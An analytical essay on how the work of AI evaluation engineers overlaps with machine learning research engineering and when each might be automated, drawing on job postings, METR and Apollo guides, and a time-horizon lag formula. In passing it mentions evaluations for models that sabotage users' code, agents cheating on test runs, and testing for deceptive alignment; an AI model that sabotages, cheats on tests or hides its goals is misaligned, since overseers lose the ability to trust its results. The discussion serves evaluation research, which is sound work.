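# How evaluation engineering overlaps with machine learning research engineering, and what that implies for its automation

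## What evaluation engineers and machine learning research engineers do

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do (its capabilities) or what it tends to do (its propensities). For example, a capability evaluation might test whether a model can write working malware, while a propensity evaluation might test whether it would sabotage its user's code if it had the chance. Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* defines evaluations broadly as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". AI developers tie their safeguards to capability thresholds in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and evaluations help determine whether a new model has crossed one.

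Evaluation engineers write a lot of software, and much of it looks like the software that machine learning research engineers write. A machine learning research engineer writes the code for experiments on models, runs them, tracks down faults and tries to improve a measured result. For example, she might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at using a web browser. She would then assemble the data, change the training code, train a model on a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), compare its score with the old model's and decide whether to keep the change. AI agents have become much better at this sort of work, but whether AI will take over evaluation work at the same time as machine learning engineering depends partly on how much the two jobs have in common.

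Many evaluations now test agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. The agent scaffold is the code around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The test harness is the code that runs the agent on a set of tasks in a controlled environment, scores the results and records them; Apollo and METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, both use Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a transcript as the complete record of a trial. The outcome is the state in which the agent leaves its environment, which can differ from what the agent reports. In the article's example, an agent may write that it has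 booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A reinforcement learning environment is an automatically scored task that developers use to train a model. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The same code can serve as both an environment and an evaluation, which is probably the best reason to expect the two jobs to overlap.

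Validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, is the concept that most distinguishes the two jobs. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, published by Arize, which sells evaluation tools, gives an example from an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra. A newer model had beaten an older one on an evaluation that involved database queries. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a query returns, and this happened to help it avoid a defect in the harness. When Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. That part of the improvement had come from a real difference in how the models wrote queries, which the evaluation was not meant to measure.

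### One evaluation from start to finish

For some years, METR has built tests of whether AI agents can do AI research. It explained in *METR is hiring ML research engineers and scientists* that it does this because systems that can automate AI engineering and research might set off an explosion in capabilities, with new dangers emerging faster than people could respond. The invented evaluation below is aimed at a small part of that threat.

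Before a concern such as "AI might speed up AI research" can be tested, someone has to turn it into a claim that could turn out false, such as "Given eight hours and one GPU, this model can cut the training time of a small language model by as much as an experienced engineer can." That person has to know which abilities the feared outcome depends on and be able to say in advance what result would be reassuring. OpenAI has a separate job for this in its Safety Systems group, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, which was listed online in July 2026. According to a job-board copy from June 2026, OpenAI expects the threat modeller to work with technical staff so that capability evaluations cover the severe risks. A machine learning experiment also starts from a hypothesis, but usually the metric already exists and the engineer's hypothesis is about how to improve it.

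The evaluator next creates the tasks. She writes instructions, supplies a slow training script as the starting point, and sets the criteria for success. She has to foresee shortcuts, such as an agent appearing to speed up training by loading a finished model from disk. The task must also be hard enough to tell strong models from weak ones and cheap enough to run many times. When METR advertised for an engineering lead in May 2024, it wanted someone who could weigh how informative an evaluation would be against the difficulty of building it and the effort of running it. People who build reinforcement learning environments face nearly all of these problems. Evaluations also become less useful as models improve. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a posting that a job board carried in August 2026, describes METR's main capability measure as close to saturation. METR was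 already working on a successor, which it expected to be running on models over the following 6 to 18 months.

The evaluator then builds an isolated environment for the agent to work in, typically a container (a sealed-off bundle of files and programs) with a GPU and restricted network access, so that the agent can't do damage or look up the answer. This infrastructure work overlaps almost completely with machine learning work. For example, OpenAI's *Principal Software Engineer, Simulation* job, online in July 2026, involves working on the layer that connects the company's product harness to its training systems. OpenAI's researchers depend on that layer for both experiments and evaluations.

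For this task, the scorer is a short program that times the agent's training script and checks that the resulting model is no worse than the original. When no program can measure success, as with the quality of a written analysis, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. They then have to check the judge against human graders. Engineers who train models by reinforcement learning write the same kind of code to produce rewards. Scorers can pass bad work or fail good work. Anthropic describes a model that "failed" an evaluation as written because it had found a better solution for the user than the evaluation's designers had allowed for.

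A score of "40% faster" is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do, so the evaluator recruits experienced engineers, gives them the same task under the same conditions and times them. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on such timings. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The baselines in machine learning experiments are normally other models, which avoids the problems of recruiting people and of their getting tired or giving up. The most similar work in machine learning research is collecting human labels for training data. In April 2025 METR was advertising for a human data lead and for an engineer to run its human data pipeline, separately from its research and software jobs.

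The evaluator builds or adapts a scaffold, then begins elicitation, which means trying to get the model to show its full ability. She rewrites prompts, adds tools, allows more computation and perhaps fine-tunes the model by training it further on examples of the task. Apollo argues for fine-tuning on the grounds that a malicious actor would do it. This work takes the same skills as research engineering, including setting batch sizes, learning rates and optimizers, and follows the same routine of changing something, running it again and keeping the change if the score goes up. A research engineer can stop when the model is good enough for its purpose, but an evaluator who wants to report that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs some reason to think that more effort wouldn't have found it.

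The evaluation engineer then runs the evaluation, with many trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. Jobs crash and requests to model providers time out, so someone has to notice the failures and fix them. Managing a batch of training runs involves similar work.

The evaluator next reads the transcripts to check whether the agent failed because it lacked the ability, because a tool was broken, or because it refused, and whether it succeeded by a route that the scorer should have blocked. Research engineers do a version of this when they go through a model's errors to find out what to fix. The evaluator also reads to decide whether the score supports the claim from the first step, and she often has to return to the task design as a result.

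Last, she reports the results. METR writes up its results for system cards (the safety documents that developers publish with a model), for regulators and for the public, and has to explain what they imply about risk. Apollo Research advertised a job, *Evals Demonstration Engineer (Contract)* (applications until September 2025), for someone to turn findings into demonstrations for policymakers.

| Step | Main skill | Counterpart in a machine learning experiment | Shared? |
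|---|---|---|---|
| State the threat and the claim | Threat knowledge; turning a worry into something testable | A hypothesis about a metric that usually exists already | Mostly particular to evaluation |
| Design tasks | Subject knowledge; foreseeing shortcuts | Building a benchmark or a reinforcement learning environment | Largely shared |
| Build the isolated environment | Containers, cloud systems, security | Training and sandbox infrastructure | Shared |
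| Write the scorer | Programming; checking LLM judges against people | Reward functions and graders | Shared |
| Time human baselines | Recruitment, study design | Collecting human labels, at a stretch | Particular to evaluation |
| Build the scaffold | Software engineering, prompting | Scaffolds for agent training and agent products | Shared |
| Elicit | Prompting, fine-tuning, trying many settings | Tuning a model to raise its score | Shared, except for when to stop |
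| Run | Scheduling, debugging, statistics | Launching and watching training runs | Shared |
| Read transcripts | Close reading; looking for confounders | Error analysis | Shared in method, different in purpose |
| Report | Inferring risk from scores; writing for outsiders | A paper or an internal memo | Partly particular to evaluation |

The last column is a judgement, and a professional benchmark builder might rate a row or two differently. The steps that consist mainly of code all have close counterparts. Stating what the test is for, finding out what humans can do, and deciding what the result means have no good counterpart, and these are the steps that connect the code to people and the outside world.

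### What employers ask for

Job postings offer a rough check on the table, since employers have some incentive to describe the work accurately. The closest match is OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*, an undated posting that was online in June 2026. The job is in Agent Post-Training, the team that trains the models behind the company's agent products. The engineer creates reinforcement learning environments, measures frontier models, studies the reliability and variance of the measurements, and helps steer the largest training runs. People in this role have built evaluations including SWE-bench Verified (software repair), MLE-bench (machine learning engineering) and PaperBench (reproducing research papers).

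OpenAI's advertisement for *Research Engineer, Codex*, also undated, is for a job improving the company's coding agents. Both advertisements describe the suitable candidate in the same eight points, word for word. One point, which would summarise either job, is that the candidate can take a vague problem with a model's behaviour, turn it into a concrete experiment, build the pipeline, run the model, analyse the result and decide what to do next.

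This is weaker evidence than it looks. The descriptions of the two teams are also nearly the same, so OpenAI may have reused a template. The evaluation job pays $205,000–380,000 and the Codex job pays $380,000–500,000, though the gap could come from seniority or the dates of the two pages. More importantly, the evaluation job had moved within OpenAI. According to a job-board copy from September 2025, the Frontier Evals team was part of Safety Systems and its mission was to track catastrophic risks. OpenAI wanted candidates who knew about AI safety risks and had a "red-teaming mindset", the habit of looking for ways to make a system misbehave. By 18 February 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a separate Frontier Evals & Environments team that served training, safety and launch decisions together. The June 2026 text doesn't include any requirement to know about risks.

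That requirement seems to have moved elsewhere in the company. Some of the September 2025 wording reappears in OpenAI's posting for a *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, which was on a job board in August 2026. The person hired will "own the scientific validity" of evaluations based on real threat models. So the near-perfect overlap in the OpenAI postings partly reflects a reorganisation in which one team took the engineering and another kept the threat knowledge. Even the biological and chemical posting, however, advertises for "exceptional research engineers".

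METR's undated posting for people to build evaluations of AI research ability was written when its technical team had about 12 members, and it was still online in November 2025. METR wanted a machine learning researcher with a strong publication record or several years of work on hard engineering or research problems. The duties were to design tasks, validate them by analysing how human baseliners performed, run evaluations on current models and test how elicitation techniques change the results. That is a high bar for machine learning skill, but it may partly reflect the subject of these evaluations, since an evaluator of AI research ability needs to know AI research just as an evaluator of hacking ability needs to know hacking.

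METR had different hiring requirements for its evaluations in general. In an undated posting online in 2024 and 2025, it asked for significant experience in Python "and/or" machine learning research engineering, plus experience using language models. It counted knowledge of cybersecurity or fraud as a bonus. It also welcomed people who had designed robust metrics for humans, and suggested that experience writing work tests or coursework might be relevant.

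Some of the jobs require no machine learning background. Apollo Research's advertisement for an *Evals Software Engineer*, with a deadline in May 2025, required production-quality Python and listed experience with language model agents or evaluations as a bonus. METR's March 2026 advertisement for an engineer to run its evaluation infrastructure, which runs many thousands of containers at once, required eight years of work with cloud systems and listed knowledge of language models as an extra (METR, 2026, job feed). A good part of evaluation engineering is therefore ordinary software engineering, and this part overlaps with machine learning research engineering because that field needs it too.

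Apollo Research's job advert *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, open until 31 October 2025, shows the distinct requirements of evaluation engineering most clearly. Apollo asked for Python and for skill in steering language models through prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. It also asked for a record of excellent scientific writing and the ability to identify and test alternative explanations for a finding "to avoid overinterpreting results". This is because, according to the starter guide, most evaluations have several possible interpretations by default, so evaluators should keep the rival ones in mind and design experiments to distinguish them. Benchmarks are also subject to Goodhart's law, meaning that a benchmark stops being a good measure once people use it as the sole target. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to look for ways in which existing benchmarks, including their own, measure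 the wrong thing.

METR has asked for similar skills. In a job-board copy from November 2025, it wanted researchers who can critique a research proposal and make something useful out of an ill-posed question. Its March 2026 posting, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, divides the skills into research science, research execution and software engineering. Research science includes the ability to notice "important but subtle methodological limitations". Good machine learning researchers also need this ability and caution in interpreting results, but evaluation employers emphasize them more, and do so in jobs that they otherwise describe as engineering.

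Unlike the other skills, threat knowledge has no obvious counterpart in machine learning research engineering, but these employers rarely require it of the engineers. METR listed it as a bonus, and OpenAI assigned it to a separate job. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, an undated posting for someone to build safeguards against cyber misuse, includes deep learning experience in its main list but a background in cybersecurity only as "nice to have".

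Over 2026 the postings have shifted towards execution. METR's March posting covered all three groups of skills, but by June METR was hiring mainly for a group that runs and improves existing evaluations, with a focus on research execution and software engineering "as opposed to research science". The August version requires software engineering, speed and close attention to detail, including the ability to spot bugs in transcripts, while research taste and strong writing are now extras. Apollo moved in a similar direction. Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025), posted that November, was for people who would own pre-deployment testing campaigns and build infrastructure. Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)*, on a job board in February 2026, puts production Python and process optimisation first and still requires writing, but no longer spells out the testing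 of alternative explanations. According to that posting, Apollo already automates parts of building, running and analysing evaluations.

The drift could mean that evaluation is turning into engineering, or that the work is splitting up, as Apollo's guide predicted it would when the field matured and its members became more specialised. METR's own explanation is that it wants to run many more evaluations than in the past, quickly and reliably enough for regulators to depend on them. We can infer from this which skills METR was short of in 2026, but not that the other skills matter less.

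Job postings also have a more basic limit, because they list skills and not hours. The same posting could describe an evaluator who spends 90% of their time on code and 10% on the claim and its interpretation, or one who splits their time evenly. Apollo comes closest to an estimate in the starter guide. It divides evaluation projects into a conceptual part (deciding what to measure and what would be strong evidence about it) and an execution part, and says that for the many straightforward questions in a young field, most of the project depends on execution. It also says that the most important safety evidence could come from a few experiments that address exactly the right question, after weeks or months of thought. This was a judgement from around 2023, and Apollo gave no figures to support it.

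Job postings also list what distinguishes applicants, which may differ from what the job involves day to day, and employers encourage people to apply without meeting every requirement. Hiring tests may be a better guide to the work. According to METR's *Careers*, its usual process draws on a code screen, take-home work tests and an in-person trial of about two days. Apollo sets a take-home test of about two and a half hours and three technical interviews close to the actual work, and advises candidates to prepare by building agent evaluations in Inspect. Candidates for either employer will probably have to show that they can build things, though a work trial can also show how they think about a result.

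This evidence supports the claim of overlap well for building and running evaluations, but less well for choosing what to test and interpreting the results. Even when two jobs require the same skills, they can differ in how easy it is to tell good work from bad and in how much harm a hidden mistake does. Evaluation work may therefore not become automatable at the same time as machine learning research engineering.

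## The case that both kinds of work will be automated together

If agents learn to do the work of a machine learning research engineer, they may well be able to do most of an evaluation engineer's work at about the same time, since the two jobs share so much code and so many routines. The same reasoning covers part of alignment research, which is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Much of it consists of experiments on models, such as training a model to have a hidden goal and then checking whether a detection method finds it. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

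1. Evaluation engineering is mostly coding and experimentation.
2. AI agents are improving faster at coding and experimentation than at other research work.
3. AI developers deliberately train agents for this work, because it speeds up their own AI development.
4. So evaluation engineering, and alignment research of the same kind, will follow the same curve of automation as machine learning research engineering.

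The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the rest of the job (deciding what to test and what a result means) won't delay the part that agents can do.

### How well the premises hold up

METR's procedure for measuring a model's time horizon gives some idea of how much of evaluation is coding and experimentation. Once staff have the model working in a scaffold, they launch about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because infrastructure breaks and tasks need repairs. Language models and keyword searches already help flag runs in which the model may have cheated, but several human reviewers check the flagged runs. An agent that could do a machine learning engineer's job could probably do most of this work. However, METR doesn't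 say how the extra days divide between repairs and review, and the procedure starts from a finished set of tasks.

The claim that agents improve fastest at coding and experimentation is the easiest part of the argument to test, using benchmarks of machine learning engineering and trials in which agents build evaluations. AI researchers expected something similar before there was much evidence. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. They reasoned that an unreliable tool is still useful for debugging because engineers can often check quickly whether a bug is gone, whereas interpreting an unexpected result takes deep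 reasoning about a new situation.

The eight participants disagreed about how far automation would go. Two predicted that within five years agents would write code and experiments from plain-language descriptions, which might cover half or more of their current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect on AI research. Most said choosing a hypothesis was vital but quick, and all eight said engineering and debugging took a lot of time. If evaluators divide their time similarly, automating the engineering would remove most of their hours, even if it left the most important decisions to them. Eight people recruited by invitation are a small sample, though, and only one worked mainly on evaluating trained models.

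OpenAI's internal measurements from 2026 partly match these expectations. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published that November, OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents completed the longer tasks more often in October than they had completed the shorter ones in March. If the tasks were otherwise comparable, the length of task that agents could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. However, OpenAI warned that they may not have been comparable, because researchers might have changed what they delegated as the models improved, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

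The breakdown by type of work fits less well, because agents were not consistently better at engineering than at other work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, which Epoch's interviewees had thought fairly easy to automate, but at only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, the reverse of what the interviewees would have predicted. These results don't refute the premise, because they measure levels of success and the premise is about rates of improvement. The analysis that researchers hand to an agent is also probably narrower than the judgement that Epoch's interviewees had in mind.

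Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects that benchmarks exaggerate the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, he argues that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark would predict. He attributes this to benchmark builders favouring tasks that a program can score, while real work is messier. Even if he is right, slower progress on real engineering would postpone the automation of both machine learning engineering and evaluation engineering. The two would be automated at different times only if evaluation work were the messier kind.

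There is good evidence that developers deliberately train agents for this work. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives the target date as March 2028. Developers also seem to have a real incentive to do this. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that roughly 80% of the speedup came from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). These numbers are hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as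 METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

### Tests that double as training tasks

The same code can serve as a reinforcement learning environment or an evaluation, so a developer that gets agents to build its training environments will also have automated much of the work of building evaluations, whether or not it cares about evaluation.

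OpenAI also combines the two kinds of work outside its evaluations team. Its undated posting for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* is for a team that works on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. The person hired will design evaluations, build agent harnesses and reinforcement learning environments, and train models, all to automate research. For example, if an agent keeps missing a certain kind of bug in training scripts, an engineer could turn this failure into a scored task, measure how often the agent catches the bug, and train the next model on variations of the task.

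The posting also covers evaluations of "research judgment" and of generating and testing hypotheses. If developers can find a way to score judgement, which a sceptic would expect agents to lack, they will train for it too.

Agents aren't yet very good at building these environments. In OpenAI's November figures, reported by iXBT, agents succeeded at 29% of tasks in the category "environments for training and evaluating models", well below their average on two-to-four-hour tasks. The shared category supports the claim that both uses depend on the same work, but the low success rate suggests that this work is among the harder parts of engineering.

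Sharing the code also doesn't make the two products interchangeable. Once a model has trained on a task, its score on that task is a poor guide to how it would do on unfamiliar ones, so evaluators need tasks that no model has trained on. Cheap production of environments would help them get new tasks, but they would still need to find out whether those tasks measure the danger they are worried about.

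Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a related argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Using AI for alignment research requires evaluating its output, which is often hard, but similar problems arise in automating capabilities research (work on making AI more capable) and other sciences. Carlsmith finds this comforting because it gives developers strong commercial reasons to solve the problems, and alignment researchers can use the solutions. How much comfort this offers depends on whether the problems are equally serious for alignment and capabilities research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* is more pessimistic. It forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will get a tenfold speedup before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering.

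### A general research skill

Another argument for a single schedule is that research ability may not divide neatly by field. In 2026, a newcomer to AI safety ranked its technical fields by how soon AI would automate them, in a LessWrong post called *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*. One commenter disagreed with ranking them at all. The commenter thought that a researcher needs general research skills plus technical knowledge of a particular area, and that language models already have enough of the knowledge but can't yet do broad, exploratory research outside narrow problems with checkable answers. A model with that general ability could work in any of the subfields, so the commenter guessed that AI would automate all of them at the same time.

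The post's author partly agreed, but replied that models will learn the core skills at different times. They will learn implementation and reviewing before they learn to handle vague tasks or have new ideas, so fields that consist mostly of implementation will be automated first. The author also accepted that once one field is automated, the others will follow soon after.

The commenter's argument supports a somewhat different conclusion from the numbered one. If exploratory ability is what models lack, then evaluation research, such as working out how to test for a new danger, would be automated along with machine learning *research* once models gain that ability. Machine learning *engineering* could be automated earlier, because much of it consists of the specified, checkable problems that the commenter agrees models can already handle.

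In November 2026, METR tested whether models could design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report in *MIT Technology Review*. This result is consistent with models lacking a general skill, but also with evaluation design being unusually hard for them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require asking the same models for new research ideas in other parts of machine learning and having experts judge those ideas just as strictly.

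### Three meanings of "same schedule"

People who expect evaluation and machine learning engineering to be automated "on the same schedule" could mean that agents will become capable of both on the same date, that agents are improving at both at the same rate, or that organisations will hand both over to agents at the same time. Any one of these could be true without the others.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a clear example of AI improving at a similar rate in two domains but reaching a given level later in one of them. METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and a separate set of self-driving data. On tasks where an agent operates a computer through its screen or a web page, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks, but they were growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind.

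Rates can also differ, even for one family of models. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the horizons of models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Those horizons doubled every 373 days, compared with every 182 days for METR's agent tasks. The two sets of tasks cover different subjects, which probably explains some of the gap.

Adoption depends on cost, access and trust as well as ability. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent computation per day in October 2026 at list prices, according to OpenAI's November figures. A small non-profit might be unable to afford that for each of its evaluators. Developers can also use their newest models internally before outside evaluators get them. An organisation might let agents run experiments unchecked, since a mistake there wastes some computation, but not trust them with a test that determines whether a model is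 safe to release.

Evaluators could also choose to automate their work early. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, argues for this in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). He expects AI to automate capabilities work, and he thinks safety work, already neglected by comparison, will have to be automated too. He also thinks researchers could automate many of their safety pipelines now.

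The numbered argument is mainly about how fast agents improve at each kind of work. Equal rates of improvement would lead to automation at the same time only if agents are about equally good at both kinds of work now, or if both need about equally long time horizons.

### How long a lag would be

Suppose that evaluation work needs a longer horizon than machine learning engineering does, but that agents are progressing towards both along the same trend. Let H be the current horizon, D the time it takes to double, and T the horizon that agents need for machine learning engineering. They will reach T after D × log2(T/H) months, because log2(T/H) is the number of doublings between H and T. If evaluation work needs a horizon k times as long, they will reach it after D × log2(kT/H) months. Subtracting the first time from the second gives

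lag = D × log2(k).

T and H cancel, so the formula works even if nobody knows how long a horizon machine learning engineering needs. If that work needed a 40-hour horizon and evaluation work needed a 160-hour horizon, k would be 4 and evaluation work would be automated two doublings later. The table uses doubling times of four and seven months, which are close to METR's published estimates for different periods.

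| Evaluation needs a horizon k times as long | Lag if horizons double every 4 months | Lag if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 8 months | 14 months |
| k = 5 | about 9 months | about 16 months |
| k = 16 | 16 months | 28 months |
| k = 50 | about 23 months | about 40 months |

Even a large difference in difficulty gives a fairly short lag, because each doubling of k adds only one doubling time to the lag. This is probably the best quantitative reason to expect the two kinds of work to be automated at about the same time. But even if AI progresses at the same rate on both, the lag could be a year or two, which could matter a great deal if AI is speeding up AI research in the meantime.

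The row for k = 5 corresponds to an actual measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time was roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon and followed a similar trend. So if developers accepted agents that succeed half the time but evaluators required 80%, evaluators would have to wait about 9 to 16 months longer for agents that could do tasks of the same length. They might well require more than 80%, which would make k larger.

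The formula can also convert a predicted lag into a value of k. David Demitri Africa, an alignment researcher, tentatively estimated in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that the automation of well-specified mathematical and theoretical work may lag that of empirical machine learning by 6 to 12 months. At the 129-day doubling time in his moderate scenario, that lag implies a k of roughly 3 to 7.

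METR's figures for computer use allow a rough check of the formula. With k between 40 and 100 and a doubling time of four months, the formula gives a lag of 21 to 27 months, which agrees with METR's "~2 years". But METR got k and the two-year lag from the same curves, so the agreement shows only that the formula describes the past correctly. METR had few domains with such short horizons, and it didn't know whether those domains would catch up or stagnate.

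The formula fails if the missing ability isn't on the same trend. METR estimated that the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling only about every 20 months. If the horizon for evaluation work doubled at that rate and the one for machine learning engineering doubled every four months, and both were four doublings short of what they needed, machine learning engineering would get there in 16 months and evaluation in 80, even though k is 1. Each further doubling that both required would add 16 months to the lag. Nobody has shown that evaluation progresses as slowly as driving, but the formula assumes equal rates, and that assumption has to be checked for each kind of work.

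For some evaluation work there may be no trend to extrapolate. One of Africa's examples is defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to write an evaluation for it and be confident that the evaluation tests the right thing. He found very little quantitative evidence on how well AI does this, and didn't expect AI to replace human judgement there within 18 months. An agent that can code for a month without help might still spend that time building a test for the wrong property. If so, multiplying its horizon by k wouldn't fix the problem, and the formula would put no limit on the lag.

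## The case that evaluation work will be automated later or in parts

An evaluation can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. When a harness crashes, the engineer sees an error message, and when a change to a training script makes a model worse, she sees it in the model's score. But if a test of hacking ability actually measures whether a model knows an obscure file format, it still produces a normal-looking number, and no one may ever notice the mistake. Agents improve fastest at work where developers can tell quickly, cheaply and reliably whether an attempt succeeded. The most important property of an evaluation is that it measures the right thing, and if evaluators can't check this quickly, cheaply and reliably, agents will probably learn evaluation engineering later than machine learning engineering.

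Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research instead thinks agents can take over some parts of evaluation work very early, perhaps before they can do AI research in general, but will need much longer for other parts. On his view, there is no single lag to estimate.

### Three ways of judging research

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* sorts research by how people can judge the results. In "number-go-up" work, they mainly ask whether a precise metric improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In what he calls normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether someone ran an experiment well and whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data. Experts have a fairly good record of agreeing on these questions because they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, neither method helps much before people have to decide, so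 they rely on thinking and arguing. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements tend to persist.

The categories depend on how others can check a result, regardless of how hard it was to think of. Einstein's work on relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

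By this standard, most of an evaluation engineer's code is number-go-up work or close to it. The engineer can check whether a container starts, whether a change to an LLM judge's instructions makes it agree with human graders more often, and whether a change in elicitation raises the model's score. However, no metric shows how far that score still is from the model's full ability.

Checking whether a test is valid is mostly normal science. For example, an evaluator who suspects that a broken tool caused most of the failures can repair it and run the test again. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of the validity of language-model benchmarks, recommends this kind of error analysis in its checklist, to find out whether models' failures track something other than the ability being tested. In one of the review's examples, Phuong and colleagues repeated their trials and found that the highest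 scores came from outputs the models were unlikely to produce, which meant that the models could do the tasks but usually didn't.

Choosing the threat and drawing conclusions about risk are the most conceptual steps. Carlsmith classifies threat models and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) as conceptual research. In the invented evaluation from earlier, an agent has to speed up the training of a small language model. An evaluator can test whether agents that do well on this task also do well on larger training jobs, but she can't directly test whether doing well leads to an explosion in AI capabilities without letting the explosion happen.

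*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the routine of capabilities research as training a model, measuring it on a benchmark, changing the training process and repeating. This gives a machine learning engineer quick feedback because she can assume that the benchmark measures something worth improving. The person who builds the benchmark has a harder job in this respect, because she has to establish that the assumption is true.

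The same paper argues that alignment researchers cannot directly measure whether a model will act against people's intentions once it is in use. They have to infer this from substitutes, including behavioural evaluations, and experts can reasonably disagree about the inference. But the paper classes writing an experiment's code as a "crisp" task, one where success is easy to verify. Its argument therefore applies to the judgement in evaluation and alignment work, and gives no reason to expect automation of the coding to lag.

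People don't have a very good record at the judgement part either. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), *Measuring what Matters* examined 445 articles on benchmarks, drawn from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six major venues for machine learning and language processing research. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the concept they were testing or didn't define it. Slightly under half came with neither an argument nor evidence that they measured it.

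The obvious checks don't fully solve this. Rerunning a benchmark can show that its scores are stable, but a benchmark with stable scores can still cover too little of its subject. Another check is to compare it with other tests of the same ability, which should give similar results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examined 56 benchmarks, points out that few if any have been properly validated, so a new benchmark may agree with an old one that is also wrong. If two reasoning benchmarks disagree, one of them may be invalid, or they may define reasoning in different but legitimate ways.

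To train agents to build valid evaluations, a developer needs reliably labeled examples of good and bad evaluations, and the published literature seems to be a poor source of them. An agent's report that a test has no flaws is also harder to check than a report of a specific flaw. An evaluator can often confirm a reported flaw with an experiment, but when the agent reports none, she can only look for flaws herself.

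The problem may be smaller for dangerous-capability tests than the evidence from published benchmarks suggests, because "Can this model break into this server?" is a much better-defined question than "How well does this model reason?"

### Pipelines first, research later

Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a process that people designed, from research automation, in which AI takes over more and more of the ideas as well as the execution. Pipeline automation needs good procedures but few new insights, so he expects its timing to vary a lot between fields, since some have much better procedures than others. He expects research automation to look broadly similar everywhere, with agents progressing from well-defined half-hour projects, where their original ideas are mostly useless, to months-long projects, where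 their ideas are as good as a top researcher's.

Pipeline automation in evaluation began some time ago. Anthropic showed in 2022 that language models could write large sets of simple questions to test other models' tendencies, and Hobbhahn says this has since become normal practice for question-and-answer tests. He expects it to continue in four steps:

1. A pipeline generates complex environments for agents in place of short questions.
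2. Developers build more human expertise into the pipeline, for example by fine-tuning models on existing evaluations.
3. Agents continuously build and improve evaluations from a high-level specification. They make many of the design decisions, but people still do the threat modelling.
4. Agents do the threat modelling too.

He suggests that specialised systems could be creating and maintaining millions of high-quality evaluations at least one model generation before AI can automate AI research and development. This would reverse the expected lag for a large part of evaluation work. He argues that building evaluations is a narrower skill than AI research and development and seems easier to formalise. As a co-founder of an evaluation organisation, he is in a good position to judge, but he presents this partly as a personal impression, and the work may seem easier to him because he has done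 so much of it. He is also comparing evaluation building with the whole of AI research and development. Machine learning engineering is only part of that, and agents might well learn it before they learn to build evaluations.

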